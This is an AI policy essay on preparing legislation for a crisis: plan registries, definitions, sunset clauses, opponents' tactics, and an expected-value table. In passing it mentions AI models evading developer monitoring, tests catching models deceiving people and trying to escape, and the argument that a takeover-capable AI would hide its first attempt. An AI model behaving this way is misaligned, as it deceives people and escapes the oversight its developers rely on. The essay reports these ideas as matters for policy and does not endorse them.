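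Agencies need plans as well as powers. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans before a crisis. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Mengesha explains that such preparation is scarce because everyone benefits from it but the burden falls on the organizations that prepare, and because a company that commits to a trigger loses flexibility.

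Such a registry would probably need a law or a willing agency. In the meantime, officials could draft a model suspension order, an incident form and a list of evaluators with security clearances, then test them in an exercise with the companies. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend exercises, partly because they let participants practice explaining the crisis to the public.

A list of legislative vehicles should give each bill's expected date, the committee that controls it and the deadline for amendments. It should include the annual defense and intelligence bills, spending deadlines and laws that are about to expire. For example, Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that business groups asked Congress in November 2026 to renew for another ten years a law on sharing information about cyber threats. The groups cited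 threats from AI, so a proposal on sharing information about AI threats would fit well in the renewal bill.

Finally, advocates need to agree on the likely causes of each type of crisis and write them down before one happens. One page per type would be enough, covering what probably went wrong, what else could explain the event, which measures would have helped, and which would not. Advocates may be reluctant to list the measures that would not have helped, since weak causal arguments were enough to pass the post-9/11 measures on airport screeners and driver's licenses. But AI investigations may take weeks, and a group that blames the wrong model on the first day will be less useful to officials once they have the facts.

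### Definitions, reporting duties and sunset clauses

Winter and Bullock want an agency, not Congress, to define a frontier model, because fixed thresholds go out of date. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

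The cyber-incident law shows the opposite danger. Congress left the definitions to an agency, and they have taken years. A bill could avoid both problems by including a definition that applies from the first day and letting the agency replace it later. The law would then still cover some entities if the rulemaking stalled.

How narrow a definition should be depends on what it triggers. A power to suspend models can do great damage if officials misuse it, so a bill should name the harms that justify it, the evidence required and the official who decides. A reporting duty is less burdensome, so it can cover near misses, such as a model that evades its developer's monitoring without hurting anyone. The duty should still apply to only a few companies at first, because most of the objections to CISA's rule concerned its breadth. A dozen AI developers could not overwhelm an agency with reports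 as thousands of infrastructure operators might.

Advocates should be equally selective about sunset clauses. An expiry date makes sense for a suspension power, which Congress might grant in a hurry and regret, but less so for whistleblower protection or threat-information sharing, where a lapse would mainly hurt the people who relied on the law. The chemical-plant security program ended when its legal authority expired, and business groups now have to lobby for the cyber-sharing law again.

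A deadline also does little good if legislators reach it knowing no more than they did at the start. Congress bargained over sunsets in 2001, then later made most of the expiring PATRIOT Act powers permanent. An AI bill could require the government to report every suspension order, the evidence behind it, the result of any court challenge and the cost to the developer. The first report should arrive several months before the power expires, so that critics have time to use it.

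### How opponents can prepare

People who expect to oppose a crisis measure can do much of the same work, including drafting a rival bill, as Patrick Leahy did in 2001. For AI, opponents of broad suspension powers could draft a version that allows the suspension of only one named model, for 30 days. Those who fear a ban on openly released models could write rules that apply only to the few that exceed a specified danger threshold.

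Advocates could also list the powers the government already has and ask what a new one would add, as Arlen Specter did in the 1995 wiretap debate. In an AI crisis, the first question would be whether the export controls used against Anthropic in June 2026 would be enough. If so, Congress might only need to add a right of appeal.

Opponents with a few votes can ask leaders to split a package into separate measures, so that members can vote for an incident-reporting rule without also accepting a surveillance power. They should also find allies outside their usual circle, as the House opponents of wider wiretap powers did in 1996.

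### The case against relying on a crisis

The most direct objection to relying on a crisis is that governments should act on the warnings they already have. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that tests have already caught AI models deceiving people and trying to escape, and that the world mostly ignored this. The Hugging Face break-in has since drawn a stronger reaction, but it led to stalled Senate talks and a voluntary accord. The Solarium Commission's record also supports the objection, because it shows that Congress can enact a great deal through ordinary bills.

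Advocates can use the same draft bill to seek a law now and to prepare for a crisis, but the two strategies can conflict. Someone who expects a crisis to bring better terms may reject a modest bill now, and a legislator can use a promise to act after a disaster as an excuse for delay. Opponents may also accuse a group that openly waits for a disaster of wanting one. A group can reduce these risks by deciding in advance what compromise it would accept this year.

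If Anyone Builds It also argues that a clear warning may never come. On this view, an AI system capable of taking over would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any visible disaster would involve a weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson. For example, if terrorists tricked a chatbot into helping them build a weapon, companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed. Similarly, governments have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though researchers still debate whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

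The same page suggests that a small AI disaster could still lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials who already wanted one were ready. It compares this to the invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before September 11. Iraq shows that a prepared group can use an unrelated event, but it's a poor model because the government justified the war with weapons that did not exist, and its credibility suffered for years. A ban won this way would be vulnerable once people noticed that it had little to do with the disaster.

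Preparation can lower the risk of misreading a crisis. Incident reports would give investigators earlier evidence, and an account of causes written in advance would stop advocates from fitting every event to the same remedy. But preparation does not help if the first serious crisis comes too late for any law to work. If that is likely, advocates should put most of their effort into laws that take effect before a crisis.

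Preparation also favors whichever group prepares the most. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, and notes that the government has weakened several bodies that might have connected safety researchers to officials. Prosecutors requested much of what became the PATRIOT Act, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord. After a cyberattack, intelligence agencies might be the best prepared with requests, and Congress could expand surveillance of AI users while leaving developers alone.

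This is a reason to doubt that crises favor good policy, but not much of a reason to stop preparing, because companies and agencies will keep preparing regardless. It also suggests that advocates should watch what others have drafted, because a company can copy a group's definitions and leave out the duties attached to them. The group will then need a sponsor who notices the omission.

The last objection is that emergency lawmaking escapes scrutiny, even when the law's supporters mean well. Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a contract dispute in which, they say, the Defense Department appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its negotiating position. Wilkinson and colleagues do want governments to have emergency powers that take effect under set conditions, subject to courts and transparency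 rules. But Mengesha warns that triggers are hard to set, since false alarms damage officials' credibility and missed alarms let harm build up.

Advocates can get some of the scrutiny done earlier by publishing their drafts, paying critics to look for flaws and asking committees for hearings. Earlier review protects a proposal only partly, because legislators can drop safeguards once they are in a hurry, as the sponsors of the Kyl–Feinstein bill did within ten months. A group could say publicly which safeguards are essential and promise to oppose its own proposal if Congress removes them. Legislators might believe this promise because the group would have to sacrifice something to keep it.

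### What preparation is worth

A simple calculation can show which of these arguments matters most. The value of preparing a proposal is the chance that a policy window opens, times the amount preparation raises the chance of adoption, times the benefit of the law, minus the cost of preparation.

Suppose a group spends $3 million over three years preparing one AI bill. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a suitable window will open in that time. If one does, the group expects its work to raise the chance that Congress adopts the bill by 5 percentage points. It values the law at $2 billion. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.05 × $2 billion, or $30 million, which leaves $27 million after subtracting the cost.

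All these numbers are invented. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Assumption | Low | Starting value | High | Value of preparation, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a window | 10% | 30% | 60% | $7 million to $57 million |
| Increase in the chance of adoption | 0.2 points | 5 points | 15 points | –$1.8 million to $87 million |
| Benefit of the law | –$1 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | –$18 million to $87 million |
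| Cost | $10 million | $3 million | $1 million | $20 million to $29 million |

With these ranges, the cost hardly matters. Preparation would break even with a 3 percent chance of a window, so that chance matters less than people's attention to predicting crises might suggest. The increase in the chance of adoption is harder to estimate and can easily be close to zero. Several detailed AI bills already exist, so another draft might add almost nothing, while winning over a committee chair could add a lot.

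The law's benefit matters most because it can be negative. A law could do harm by giving the government a power that it abuses, or by setting weak rules that satisfy Congress and keep it from passing stronger ones. In that case, better preparation makes the result worse. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5 percent chance of a positive effect would justify the money spent on a measure, but this holds only if the other 95 percent of outcomes waste the money without doing harm. Advocates control the draft but not the final text, so they should estimate the average benefit of the versions that Congress might pass.

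The same arithmetic can help a group decide whether to wait for a crisis. In the starting case, preparing for one raises the overall chance of a law by 1.5 percentage points (30 percent of 5). Spending the $3 million on passing the bill in an ordinary session would be just as good if it raised the chance by the same amount, and could be better, because a law passed now might prevent the first disaster. If that made an early law worth $3 billion, an increase of one percentage point would be enough to match the value of preparing for a crisis. A group with a realistic chance of getting its text into next year's defense bill should probably spend the money there first, and keep the draft up to date in case the attempt fails.
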